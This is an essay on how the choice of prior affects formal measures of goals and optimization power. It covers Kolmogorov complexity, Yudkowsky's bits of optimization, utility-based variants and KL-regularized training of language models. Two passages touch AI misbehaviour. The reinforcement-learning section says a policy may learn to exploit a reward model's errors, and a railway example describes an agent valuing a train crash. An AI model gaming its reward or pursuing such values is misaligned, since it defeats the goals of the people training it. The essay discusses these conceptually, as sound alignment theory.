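# How the choice of prior shapes formal definitions of goals and optimization power

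## Goals, policies, priors and universal machines

Researchers have proposed several mathematical definitions of what it means for a system to have a goal, to pursue a goal well, or to push the world towards some outcomes and away from others. Each definition includes a prior, which is a weighting over possibilities that someone must choose before looking at the system. The prior might weight the outcomes that could have happened anyway, or the goals that the system might have. Two people with different priors can reach different conclusions about the same system.

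Priors are hard to avoid here because any behaviour is optimal for some utility function, where a utility function is a rule that gives a score to each whole course of events. One such function gives 1 to exactly that behaviour and 0 to everything else. A chess player who resigns on the first move therefore maximizes some utility function, and so does a falling stone. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* uses the example of a creature that just twitches. If "it has a goal" means only "it maximizes some utility function", the phrase is true of everything and carries no information. It becomes informative once some utility functions count for more than others.

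### Agents, environments and scores

In the usual formalism, an agent and an environment take turns. At each step the agent picks an action and the environment returns an observation. The history is the record of actions and observations so far. A policy, usually written π, is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, after every history. The environment is a rule that gives a probability for each possible next observation, given the history and the latest action. Together, a policy and an environment determine a probability for every complete history.

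Much of the literature uses a special case, the Markov decision process, in which the agent observes the state of the world and the probabilities for the next state, T(s′ | s, a), depend only on the current state s and the action a. A reward function R(s, a) scores each step. The agent's total score is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total score. Summing rewards along a history always yields a utility function, but many utility functions depend on the history in ways that no reward for single steps can reproduce.

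The trick with the stone can be written in these terms. For a policy π that never randomizes, let U(h) = 1 if every action in the history h is the one π would have taken at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise. Following π always gives a utility of 1, the maximum, and any policy with some chance of departing from π has a lower expected utility. For a policy that randomizes, let U(h) = 1 if the policy could have produced h, and U(h) = 0 otherwise. The policy is still optimal, but it is no longer the only optimal one. The trick also works with rewards. If π picks its action from the present state alone, set R(s, a) = 1 when a is π's action in s, and R(s, a) = 0 otherwise.

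However, the trick works only if the set of admissible goals is rich enough. For example, suppose a cleaning robot works in three rooms that form a ring. At each step it can stay where it is or move on to the next room, and it circles forever. If rewards may depend only on which room the robot is in, circling is optimal only when all three rooms carry the same reward, because otherwise the robot would do better to stop in a best room. But equal rewards make every policy optimal, so the only goal of this kind that fits the circling is complete indifference. If rewards may also depend on the action, a reward for moving explains the same behavior. The explanation therefore depends on which goals are admissible, and choosing them is already a choice of prior, because it gives zero weight to every goal left out.

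The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah built an argument on the unrestricted case, which *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates in three steps. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so the fact that a system maximizes some utility function does not show that its behaviour is goal-directed. The comment accepts this as technically sound and turns to the question of when it is a good idea to model a system as a maximizer, which seems the right question. The stone's utility function only repeats its trajectory, so writing it down requires already knowing where the stone will go. For a strong chess player, "wants to win" is three words long and helps to predict play in positions that nobody has seen before. The difference has a lot to do with length, so most proposals at some point give more weight to goals with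 short descriptions.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

Weighting goals by length requires a language to write them in. Algorithmic information theory uses programs for a chosen universal machine U, which is a computer or programming language that can run every program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x. The string can encode anything finite, such as a picture, a policy, a table of rewards, or the rules of an environment.

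A million zeros have very low complexity because a short loop prints them, but a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million because short programs are scarce. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) shows, by counting short programs, that fewer than one string in 2ᶜ has a program more than c bits shorter than the string. For c = 20, that is less than one in a million.

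Lengths turn into probabilities through an idea of Ray Solomonoff's, one of the founders of the field. Feed the machine random bits from a fair coin until it has read a complete program. A particular program p of length |p| comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), so the probability that the machine prints x is

m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that print x.

This is the universal prior. Bédard illustrates it with a monkey typing at a computer instead of a typewriter. He also explains a problem that held up Solomonoff's first version. Bits added after the end of a program may have no effect on its output. If each extended version counts as another program for x, the 2ⁿ extensions of length n each have 2^(−n) of the original weight. Together they add the full original weight for every n, so the sum is infinite. The solution is to allow only programs that mark their own end, so that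 no program is the beginning of another. The weights of all such programs sum to at most 1.

Most of m(x) comes from the shortest programs. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states the coding theorem, a standard result that m(x) lies between c₁·2^(−K(x)) and c₂·2^(−K(x)), where the constants depend on the machine but not on x. Programs at least k bits longer than the shortest one contribute a share of m(x) that shrinks like 2^(−k). For most purposes, the universal prior can therefore be treated as halving the weight for each extra bit of complexity.

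No program can compute K(x) for every string x. If one could, a second program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first with complexity above some number B. The second program would need a fixed number of bits for its instructions plus roughly 2 log₂ B bits to specify B, which for large B is far less than B. This is a contradiction, because a string with complexity above B can't be printed by a program shorter than B bits. Any program that prints x still gives an upper bound on K(x), so a definition of goals that uses K can at best be approximated.

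A preference for simple goals is also not enough by itself to rule out goals for the stone and the twitching creature. A utility function that rewards exactly what a policy π does is never much more complex than π, because a program for π plus a fixed piece of code that checks actions against it can compute the function. If π is complicated and some short goal also accounts for it, the preference strongly favours the short goal. But "always twitch" is a short policy, so the utility function that rewards exactly that is short too. To rule out a goal for the twitching creature, a definition has to compare the goal's complexity with something, such as the length of a plain description of the behaviour.

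### The invariance theorem

K(x) depends on the choice of U, which looks fatal for a measure that is meant to be objective. The invariance theorem is the standard reply. Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found it independently in the 1960s, as *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) recounts. For two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

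|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter for V written in the language of U, which is a program i such that U, when it reads i followed by any program q, does what V would do with q alone. If q is the shortest program that makes V print x, then i followed by q makes U print x, so K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |i|. The interpreter's length |i| does not depend on x. The same argument with U and V swapped gives a bound in the other direction, so K_U(x) and K_V(x) differ by at most c, the length of the longer of the two interpreters.

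So the shortest Lisp program for a string and the shortest Python program for it never differ by more than some fixed number of bits, whatever the string. (The proof does assume machines that accept q as it stands. Bédard mentions a universal machine that demands q in unary notation, as a long row of ones. It can run everything, but it pays far more than a constant for doing so.)

Bédard grants that c "may be large" but treats it as irrelevant for long enough strings. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* quotes a remark in which Kolmogorov supposed, without proof, that reasonable choices of machine would give estimates differing by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands.

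The invariance theorem allows two universal machines to disagree about an object's complexity by up to a constant, say 200 bits. For an object with a complexity of a million bits, this is 0.02 per cent, which is negligible for file compression. It matters for a prior because the weight 2^(−K) is exponential in K. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* notes, an additive constant on K becomes a multiplicative constant on m. If the machines disagree about the complexity of one hypothesis by 200 bits and agree about its rival, the prior odds between the hypotheses change by a factor of 2²⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. If they also disagree by 200 bits about the rival, in the opposite direction, the factor is 2⁴⁰⁰.

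The invariance theorem even allows any goal to be made the simplest one, because the universal machine can be chosen after the goal. Let z be any string, such as a table of the twitcher's utility function, and let V be a machine that first reads one bit. If the bit is 0, V prints z and stops. If the bit is 1, V runs the rest of the program as U would. V is universal, and z has a complexity of exactly 1 on it, while every other string's complexity is at most one bit higher on V than on U. The invariance theorem still holds for U and V, with a constant of at least K_U(z) − 1.

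V is obviously rigged, and a natural rule for excluding it is to admit only machines for which some reference machine has a short interpreter. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers this rule and points out that it just moves the choice to the reference machine. In a 2010 paper, Markus Müller let universal machines emulate one another at random and looked for a stable long-run distribution over them, in which awkward machines would be rare because they are hard to emulate. No such distribution exists over the set of all machines. Müller found that restricting the set can remove some of the dependence on the choice of machine in some situations, but the restriction must itself be chosen.

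For prediction, this may not matter much in the long run. Posterior odds are prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so a handicap of 200 bits disappears once the observations are 2²⁰⁰ times as probable under the handicapped hypothesis as under its rival, which can easily happen with a long run of data. When the universal prior predicts a deterministic computable sequence, K bounds the number of wrong predictions, so changing the machine changes that bound only by a constant. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives this result and adds that no such theorem can hold for AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses the universal prior to choose actions.

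Hypotheses about goals are often harder to tell apart by observation than hypotheses about sequences. The same action can be best for two different goals in every situation, and then both hypotheses assign the same probability to everything the agent might do. The likelihood ratio between them is 1 however long anyone watches, so their odds stay at the prior odds set by the choice of machine.

### The reference class problem

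Some of the definitions don't need programs or a universal machine. They depend on how probable an outcome would have been without the agent's efforts, and assigning that probability raises an older problem in the philosophy of probability.

Suppose an insurer wants the probability that a customer, Alice, will die within the next twelve months. Alice's next year happens only once, so the insurer looks at people like Alice and counts how many of them died within a year. But people of the same age and weight may have one death rate and people with the same medical conditions another, and neither group contains the other. The insurer can't resolve this by narrowing the group to people who match Alice in every respect, because there are none. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) uses this example to illustrate the reference class problem. A theory of what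 causes death would help the insurer choose a group, but the theory must also be checked against data, and several theories may fit the data equally well.

Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* argues that the problem affects the main alternatives to the frequency view of probability as well as the frequency view itself. These alternatives include the classical view, on which probability is a share of equally possible cases, and the subjectivist view, on which it is a degree of belief. On the classical view, we have to choose the cases before we can weight them equally, and the choice can change the probability. If the cases are the three rooms, the cleaning robot ends up in the kitchen with probability one third. If they are the floor tiles and the kitchen has a tenth of them, the probability is one tenth.

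Roth and Tolbert are more hopeful about predictions for large groups. If two models disagree about many customers, the insurer can test both models on that group, and at least one will turn out wrong and can be improved. They offer no such remedy for a single prediction about one person. A measure of optimization is usually closer to the single case, since it depends on how likely one agent's outcome was to happen anyway.

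### Where a prior can enter

Formal definitions of goals and optimization have four places for a prior, and some definitions use more than one of them.

- Outcomes: a baseline distribution over the ways things might have turned out fixes how improbable the actual result was, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power converts that improbability into bits.
- Policies: a distribution over ways of behaving, or one particular reference policy, stands for unremarkable behaviour against which to compare the agent's own.
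- Environments: a measure of general intelligence adds up an agent's success across many environments, and the weights in the sum determine how much each success is worth.
- Reward functions: anyone who infers a goal from behaviour has to choose among the many reward functions that fit the behaviour equally well.

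## Yudkowsky's bits of optimization and the choice of baseline

Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power expresses how small a target an agent has hit. It takes two inputs: a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes, and a baseline, which gives each outcome a probability. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, adds up the baseline probability of every outcome that ranks at least as high as the one that happened, and takes the negative base-2 logarithm of the sum. For an outcome x, an ordering ⪰ and a baseline P,

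OP(x) = −log₂ P(y ⪰ x),

where y is a random outcome from the baseline. An outcome in the top quarter of the baseline scores 2 bits, and a one-in-a-million outcome scores about 20.

Suppose a panel has 20 switches, an agent prefers to have more of them up, and all 20 end in the up position. No other setting is as good, so the score depends only on the probability of "all up" under the baseline.

If there are finitely many outcomes, the post's baseline can be a simple count, with equal weight for each outcome. The post also describes the baseline as the probabilities that the outcomes would have without optimization. For the panel, these two descriptions agree only if the switches, left alone, are equally likely to end in any setting.

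### Four baselines for one panel

Here are the scores for 20 switches up, and for a slightly worse outcome with 18 up, under three baselines.

| Baseline | 20 up | 18 up |
|---|---|---|
| Every setting is equally likely | 20 bits | 12.3 bits |
| Each switch is up with probability 0.9, independently of the others | 3.0 bits | 0.6 bits |
| Every number of switches up, from 0 to 20, is equally likely | 4.4 bits | 2.8 bits |

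Only one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible settings has every switch up, which gives the 20 bits. This assumes that, without the agent, each switch would be up half the time, independently of the others.

If springs usually push the switches up, a suitable baseline might give each switch a 0.9 probability of being up. All 20 switches would then be up without the agent about 12 per cent of the time, so an agent that wanted this outcome would score only about 3 bits for achieving it. An agent that wanted every switch down, and succeeded, would score 66 bits. If up and down were equally likely, each agent would score 20 bits.

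The 4.4 bits come from treating the panel as having 21 outcomes instead of a million, which looks natural because the agent cares only about how many switches are up. This treatment assumes that an unattended panel is as likely to have 20 switches up as 10, although 184,756 settings have 10 up and only one has 20. The assumption would make sense if a single dial set the number of switches that are up.

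The universal prior is a fourth option, and it assumes that simple outcomes tend to happen by themselves. One commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* suggested using it with a "simple" reference machine to compare optimizers across different problems. For a panel with n switches, a short program can print "all up" with a loop, and its length varies mainly because it needs roughly log₂ n bits to specify n. The score therefore grows only like log n. A million switches would give about 20 bits plus a constant, compared with a million bits from counting. If the baseline takes n as known, the program doesn't have to specify it, and the score stops growing with n.

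For only 20 switches, the constant matters more than the logarithm, and the constant depends on the universal machine. A machine designed to favour "all up" can lower the score to 1 bit, and one designed to favour "all down" can raise it above 1,000.

Whatever the baseline, a better outcome never scores lower than a worse one under the same preference ordering, because fewer outcomes are at least as good. The baseline affects the size of the gap between their scores, and how each score compares with that of an agent with different preferences.

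### How to divide the outcomes, and what would have happened anyway

When we count outcomes, the score also depends on how finely we describe them. If each switch has one up position but three separate notches for down, the panel has 4²⁰ settings, and "all up" scores 40 bits instead of 20, although the agent has done the same thing. Similarly, if a program has to print the smallest number it can and prints 0, it scores 33 bits with a ten-digit printer and 66 with a twenty-digit one.

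A commenter under Yudkowsky's post objected to the whole measure on these grounds. Search spaces are often unbounded, and enlarging one doesn't always make a problem harder. For example, finding a short program that reproduces the human genome is probably just as hard whether programs can be up to one gigabyte or up to ten.

Assigning probabilities to outcomes makes the score less dependent on how the outcomes are divided. If the three notches together have probability one half, splitting the down position into three changes nothing. If nobody would ever print a twenty-digit number by accident, the extra numbers get almost no weight. Without probabilities, an agent could get an enormous score by preferring that the laws of physics continue to hold, since we can list any number of ways they might have failed. A measure described as needing no baseline usually has one anyway, because it gives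 equal weight to each outcome on somebody's list.

We still have to define "without the agent". Strictly, an outcome in which the agent is standing next to the panel has probability zero in a world without the agent. We therefore have to ignore the agent's presence and compare only the switches, which is a choice about how to group outcomes. We also have to decide what else to hold fixed. If a colleague would have put the switches up had the agent stayed at home, the baseline probability of "all up" is close to 1 and the agent's score is close to zero. If the baseline removes the colleague too, the score rises again. We have to locate the agent before we can remove it, so the measure is better for checking a suspected optimizer than for finding one.

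The score depends on ignorance of what would happen without the agent, and some critics object to this. In a deterministic world, someone who knew everything would give "all up" a probability of 0 or 1 without the agent, so the score would be infinite or zero. But learning more about the agent itself doesn't reduce the score. An engineer who knows that a robot will raise every switch can still give it 20 bits, because the baseline concerns the panel without the robot. The engineer could estimate the baseline by leaving many panels alone and counting how many end all up, though for a one-in-a-million outcome this would take millions of panels. The engineer would also have to decide which panels are similar enough to include, which is the reference class problem again.

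### When a system has preferences at all

So far we have taken the ordering as given. If we could choose any ordering after seeing the outcome, the score would be meaningless. For example, if we tossed a coin 30 times and then chose an ordering that ranks the resulting sequence above all others, the coin would score 30 bits.

Yudkowsky's answer uses minimum message length, a version of Occam's razor in which the best theory is the one with the shortest total message, counting both the theory and the data described with its help. A statement of what a mind wants and how powerful it is must shorten the description of events by more than the statement's own length. In the coin example, specifying the favourite sequence takes 30 bits and saves 30 bits. Claiming that a mind exists takes additional bits, so the total message is longer than it would be without these claims.

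Suppose that "there is an agent" takes 40 bits to describe, "it wants switches up" takes 10, and "it always succeeds" takes 5, for a total of 55. Listing the switch positions on one panel takes 20 bits, so the list is shorter than the agent description. For ten panels, the list takes 200 bits, and the agent description is 145 bits shorter. But "every switch is up" might take only 10 bits, and it describes all ten panels without an agent. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a coin that always lands heads, which can be described without adding that the coin wants to land that way.

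An agent becomes the better explanation when other people interfere. Suppose someone pushes the switches down every night, glues one in place on Tuesday and locks the room on Wednesday. By noon each day all 20 are up again, on Tuesday with the help of a solvent and on Wednesday with a borrowed key. "Every switch is up" no longer fits, and a mechanical account would need a different explanation for each day. According to Yudkowsky, talk of optimization is useful when we can't predict the steps in detail but can still predict a narrow final outcome. The criterion therefore depends on the observer. A mind able to simulate human brains in full might not need the idea that people want things.

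An observer then infers both the agent's preferences and its power from the same evidence. Some of the observations are used to infer what the agent wants and some to infer how powerful it is, and the rest must match what these two conclusions predict.

Subtracting an ordering's description length from its score protects against chance patterns. Suppose ordering i takes cᵢ bits to describe, in a code where no description is the beginning of another. Under the baseline, the probability that ordering i scores at least cᵢ + t bits is at most 2^(−cᵢ−t). In such a code the sum of 2^(−cᵢ) over all orderings is at most 1, so the probability that at least one ordering scores at least t bits more than its description length is at most 2^(−t). For t = 20, that is about one in a million.

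The guarantee holds only if the baseline is right. The description lengths cᵢ also depend on the language used, so the criterion adds a second prior, over preferences. If "it wants switches up" takes 200 more bits to state in another language, we need ten more panels to reach the same conclusion.

### Bits as evidence

*Measuring Optimization Power* also treats a high score as strong evidence that an optimizer was involved. A commenter objected that this repeats a well-known mistake with p-values, which give the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. To update on evidence, we need the probability of the actual outcome both with and without an optimizer. If we know that any optimizer would reach at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though it would rarely happen by chance.

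If all settings of the panel's 20 switches are equally likely, the probability of finding at least 15 up is about 1 in 48, so 15 up scores 5.6 bits. But if anyone who wanted the switches up would have raised all 20, then finding 15 up proves that nobody was trying to raise them.

The objection is correct about inference. The commenter adds that the measure would work if an optimizer were equally likely to reach any number of bits, but that this assumption should be stated. The message-length criterion partly deals with the objection, because the message has to include how powerful the mind is, and a claim about power makes some scores more likely than others. The score alone describes how unusual a result was but doesn't identify its cause.

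### Difficulty, luck and effort

Several other criticisms start from cases where the number of bits doesn't match how impressive an achievement seems. A commenter called Toby compared two tasks that each require an output of 10 million bits. In one, no two neighbouring bits may differ. Only two outputs qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the other, the output must be a pleasant song in MP3 format. Many more outputs qualify, so success scores less, yet writing a song seems much harder than printing zeros.

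Yudkowsky replied that the constant string seems easy because people immediately see a short program for it. Someone who could only try random outputs and be told whether each was right would find the constant string harder than the song. He concluded that human impressiveness is a more complicated notion than optimization power and should be built on top of it.

We can also read this as a disagreement about the baseline. Equal weights fit a blind search through outputs, and the universal prior fits a search through programs, where the constant string comes up early. The post describes a third baseline, people's own abilities. A solution that anyone finds at once then seems probable, and only a better one counts. Against this baseline, raising 20 switches on request scores close to zero. Yudkowsky used the idea to explain that many people in 2008 saw no progress in AI because the systems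 still did worse than what people found obvious.

Other examples show that an agent's score can differ from its skill. If a village idiot learns the password to an enormous forgotten bank account, he can bring about outcomes that Einstein can't. And an AI that only wants a certain coin not to land heads can never score more than about 1 bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and builds a vast structure around a star to make sure. An agent's highest possible score is the improbability of its favourite outcomes, so agents with easily satisfied preferences always score low. Yudkowsky answered some of these worries in advance by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" rather than as the number of bits in one domain.

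Repetition causes a different problem. Bits add up across independent tasks, so a machine that solves a 3-bit puzzle twice gets 6 bits without having become any better at it. A comment under the post suggests calling the total "optimization pressure" and reserving "optimization power" for the average score per attempt. *Optimization*, a reference page by the agent-theory research group Dovetail, instead uses "optimization power" for optimization per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. It also says that researchers still don't agree on what optimization is.

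None of these scores directly includes the resources the search uses. In a discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, one participant said the measure had little practical use, and another replied that it already includes resources such as processor time and memory. It does if the preference ordering covers them, so that an outcome with a wasted week of computing ranks lower. Otherwise a fast search and a slow one with the same result get the same score.

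In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) measure biological intelligence as the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of a random walk's cost of reaching a goal to the organism's cost. They apply this to amoebae that move along chemical gradients and to flatworms that regrow their heads after exposure to barium. By this measure, the organisms are between two hundred and a sextillion (10²¹) times as efficient as the random walk.

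The random walk is again a choice of baseline, and other blind searches would give different scores. Suppose that all 20 switches start down and an agent raises them one by one, in 20 moves. A search that tries completely random settings needs about a million attempts on average, which gives the agent a score of 4.7 if each attempt counts as one move. A search that picks one switch at random each time and leaves it up from then on is hardly more intelligent, but because it keeps its progress, it needs only about 72 picks on average, and the agent's score falls to 0.6.

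### Taking account of how much better an outcome is

An ordering records which outcomes are better, but not by how much. If all settings of the 20 switches are equally likely, "all up" scores 20 bits even if the last switch turns on a hospital's power supply and the other 19 turn on lamps.

When an agent's results vary, the obvious extension is to average the bits over the outcomes it achieves, but the choice of baseline can then reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose one agent always gets 18 switches up, and another gets 20 up half the time and 10 up half the time. With equally likely settings, the steady agent averages 12.3 bits and the erratic one 10.4. With the springs, the steady agent averages 0.6 bits and the erratic one 1.5.

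Researchers have therefore tried to use utilities, which also express how much better one outcome is than another. But a utility function has no natural zero or unit, because adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes no choice between gambles.

One variant avoids this by measuring utility from the worst outcome. It calculates what share of the baseline's expected utility, above that minimum, comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one, and takes the negative logarithm. If utility is the number of switches up and all settings are equally likely, "all up" scores 19 bits. Adding an impossible outcome with a utility of minus a million, such as the panel destroying the city, raises the score to almost exactly 20 bits. The differences between the possible outcomes are then so small compared with their distance from the minimum that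 the variant gives nearly the same result as Yudkowsky's original measure.

Another variant, based on work by John Wentworth, converts a utility function u into a probability distribution proportional to 2^u and counts how many bits closer an action brings the world to that distribution. This number equals the gain in expected utility. If each switch that is up gives one point of utility, going from 10 such switches to 20 counts as 10 bits. If each gives two points, the same change counts as 20 bits.

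A more systematic approach lists the properties that a good measure should have and checks which measures have them. Let P be the baseline, Q the distribution of outcomes that the agent brings about, and u a utility function on a finite set of outcomes. Six natural requirements are:

- The measure varies continuously with P, Q and u.
- Multiplying u by a positive number changes nothing.
- Adding a constant to u changes nothing.
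- The score is zero if expected utility is the same under Q as under P.
- Higher expected utility under Q always means a higher score.
- If the agent brings about Q₁ with probability λ and Q₂ otherwise, its score is the same mixture of their two scores.

Any measure with all six properties is just expected utility in other units. The mixture requirement means that the score must be an average over outcomes of some function f. Since a higher expected utility must always mean a higher score, f ranks all gambles in the same order as u. By a standard theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, f is then u multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The zero requirement fixes the constant, so the score has the form

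(expected utility under Q − expected utility under P) / s,

where the scale s may depend on P and u. The standard deviation of utility under the baseline is one possible scale, as long as the baseline has some spread. For the panel this gives 4.5 with equally likely settings, 1.5 with the springs, and 1.7 with 21 equally likely counts.

This is sometimes called an impossibility result. The impossibility comes from a seventh, informal condition that the measure should reveal something expected utility does not. A clever choice of s might still meet that condition, though it isn't obvious which one would.

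Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over outcomes, satisfies the two requirements about rescaling and the one about mixtures, but fails the other three. The steady and erratic agents show one failure. The steady agent has 18 switches up on average and the erratic agent only 15, yet the erratic agent scores higher against the springs. The measure also fails the zero requirement because even random outcomes get positive scores, so the average can be as high as 1.44 bits with no agent at all.

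Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up the mixture requirement instead. In this proposal, the score for an improvement is the smallest change to the baseline that would achieve at least the same expected utility, so an agent gets no credit for disturbing the world more than necessary. The size of the change is the KL divergence from P to the new distribution. As proposed, this makes the score for certainly getting all 20 switches up infinite, because the new distribution rules out settings that the baseline allows. If we swap the two distributions in the formula, the scores are 20 bits with equally likely settings and 3.0 with the springs, exactly as in Yudkowsky's measure. (Applied to an agent's behaviour instead of outcomes, KL divergence from a starting policy gives another family of measures.)

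The requirements constrain what we do with P, and none of them helps to choose it.

### Movement up an ordering

Alex Altair, who has developed Yudkowsky's idea further, treats optimization as something that happens to a whole system over time. Dovetail uses the same approach and calls a system "optimizing" when it moves to higher-ranked states in a given ordering. This doesn't require an agent, so a ball rolling into a valley qualifies if the ordering favours lower positions, as does a gas spreading through a container if the ordering favours higher entropy.

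The ordering alone shows whether the state has improved. To measure how much, Altair adds a probability distribution over states, calculates Yudkowsky's score for the earlier and later states, and takes the difference. Going from 18 switches up to 20 switches up scores 7.7 bits if all settings are equally likely and 2.5 bits with the springs. Taking differences still requires a baseline, but it solves the problem that random outcomes get positive scores, because a state that doesn't change scores zero.

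*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) criticizes this approach for leaving too many choices open. If the switches keep moving, someone has to decide when to read the panel. We might wait until the switches settle, but then we need a test for whether they have settled. We might require every state to be at least as good as the one before, but this would exclude an agent that briefly lowers a switch to repair it. We can't average over time, because ranks are not quantities.

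When chance is involved, an ordering alone can't compare the steady agent with the erratic one. The post considers taking the baseline from a reference agent, such as one that does nothing, and calculating the probability of each state at each moment when that agent is in charge. The bits can then be averaged and added up. But the post argues that the best optimizer is then simply the agent with the highest total reward, with bits as the reward, so the ordering alone no longer determines which agent is best.

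This seems right, and it explains the reversal between the two agents. Averaging bits treats them as utilities, and the baseline determines those utilities. With equally likely settings, dropping from 18 raised switches to 10 loses 11.5 bits, far more than the 7.7 bits gained by going from 18 to 20. With the springs, the same drop loses only 0.6 bits and the gain is 2.5. The agent's own preferences don't determine which of these gambles is worth taking. Yudkowsky mentions a way to use a real utility function, by measuring how improbably high a plan's expected utility is among all possible plans. Vanessa Kosoy's definition of goal-directed intelligence applies the same idea to policies.

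### Newer measures with the same input

*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) replaces the ordering with a set of valid outcomes that would be rare without the system. If the set has probability δ under the baseline and p with the system present, the score is (p − δ)/δ. An agent that always gets all 20 switches up scores about a million when all settings are equally likely and 7.2 with the springs. Adding 1 and taking the base-2 logarithm gives 20 and 3.0 again.

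Chattopadhyay presents this as a universal scale for physical systems, language models and human writers. A Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts the molecules of a gas, scores about 10³¹⁴⁶ for a tiny reduction in entropy. The baseline for the demon is the behaviour of the gas without it. The baseline for text may be a model that predicts each word from the few words before it, a weaker language model, or a fixed way of choosing words. Chattopadhyay states that a score is relative to the baseline, the test of validity and the level of detail. A writer's score and a demon's score have no common baseline, so it is hard to see what comparing them would mean.

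In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) instead define an optimizer as a rule that takes a baseline prior over states, a value function and a power k, and returns a new distribution. The prior must give every state some weight, and it is unchanged at k = 0. As k increases, expected value never falls, and in the limit all the probability moves to states with values arbitrarily close to the maximum. They call an agent's value function catastrophic if, for every such prior and every optimizer, optimizing it drives expected human value to its minimum in the limit.

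One of their examples, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies the prior probability of each state by e^(k × value) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a state's value is the number of switches that are up. At k = 1, the probability of "all up" is 0.2 per cent if the prior makes all settings equally likely and 45 per cent if the prior comes from the springs. At k = 10, it is above 99.9 per cent with either prior. The prior's large effect under weak optimization almost disappears when optimization is very strong.

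However, k doesn't measure strength on a common scale, because another optimizer that satisfies the definition jumps straight to a best state for any k above zero. The prior also affects how Cross and colleagues measure the match between an agent's values and human values. They use the share of states on which the two differ, and their simplest model weights every state equally. In their railway example, an agent controls two switches with four possible settings. It agrees with people about three settings but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which the trains crash, so it disagrees about a quarter of the states. If we described each safe setting as ten separate states, the disagreement would fall to 1 in 31, but the agent would still aim for the crash.

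## Distance from a reference policy as a measure of optimization

For language models, the baseline can be an actual model. Developers usually train a language model first to predict text and then to imitate example answers. They then use reinforcement learning to make its answers score well on some reward. Researchers call the model from before reinforcement learning the reference policy. It gives a definite probability to every possible answer, so researchers don't have to guess what the model would have written without reinforcement learning. The trained model's distance from the reference policy is used to measure how strongly training has optimized the reward.

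The usual distance is KL divergence. If π(y | x) is the trained model's probability of giving response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the reference policy's, then for that prompt

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], summed over all responses y.

The divergence is zero if the two models give every response with the same probability, and infinite if the trained model sometimes gives a response that the reference never gives. A model that always gives one particular response is 6.9 nats from a reference that gives it one time in a thousand, but 0.7 nats from a reference that gives it half the time.

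### The penalty in training

Many developers also subtract the divergence from the reward. In the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, training looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The reward r usually comes from a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Without a penalty, the policy may learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

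The policy that maximizes this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β). This is the Boltzmann optimizer of Cross and colleagues with k = 1/β. The formula also has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward in place of the evidence.

Suppose the reference is 1,000 times as likely to give answer A as answer B, but B's reward is 1 higher. With β = 0.2, the reward multiplies the odds for B by e⁵, or about 148, so A remains almost seven times as likely. With β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and B becomes 22 times as likely as A. If the reward model has overrated B, the reference's low probability for B is the only protection against that error. *GARDO* (2025), which deals with image generators, points out that there is no such protection when the reference gives two outputs the same probability. The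 reward alone then determines which is more likely.

### Two figures for the best of 16

A simpler way to optimize a reward is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward. Let n be 16, and suppose that rewards vary continuously, so that no two responses tie. Let u be the share of the reference's responses that a given response beats. For a single random response, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of 16 falls below some value of u only if all 16 responses do, which has probability u¹⁶, so its probability density is 16u¹⁵. A response with rank u is therefore 16u¹⁵ times as likely as it was under the reference. The average of ln u for the winner is −1/16, which gives

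KL = average of ln(16u¹⁵) = ln 16 − 15/16 ≈ 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits.

Yudkowsky's optimization power gives a different figure. The baseline probability of doing at least as well as a response with rank u is 1 − u, so the score in nats is −ln(1 − u). For one random response, this score follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The largest of 16 independent scores of this kind has an average of

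H(16) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16 ≈ 3.38 nats, or 4.88 bits.

The two figures differ because KL divergence measures how much the distribution of responses has changed, while optimization power measures how rarely the reference policy would do at least as well. With n = 1, the KL divergence is zero but the average optimization power is 1 nat, which accounts for 1 nat of the 1.55-nat gap.

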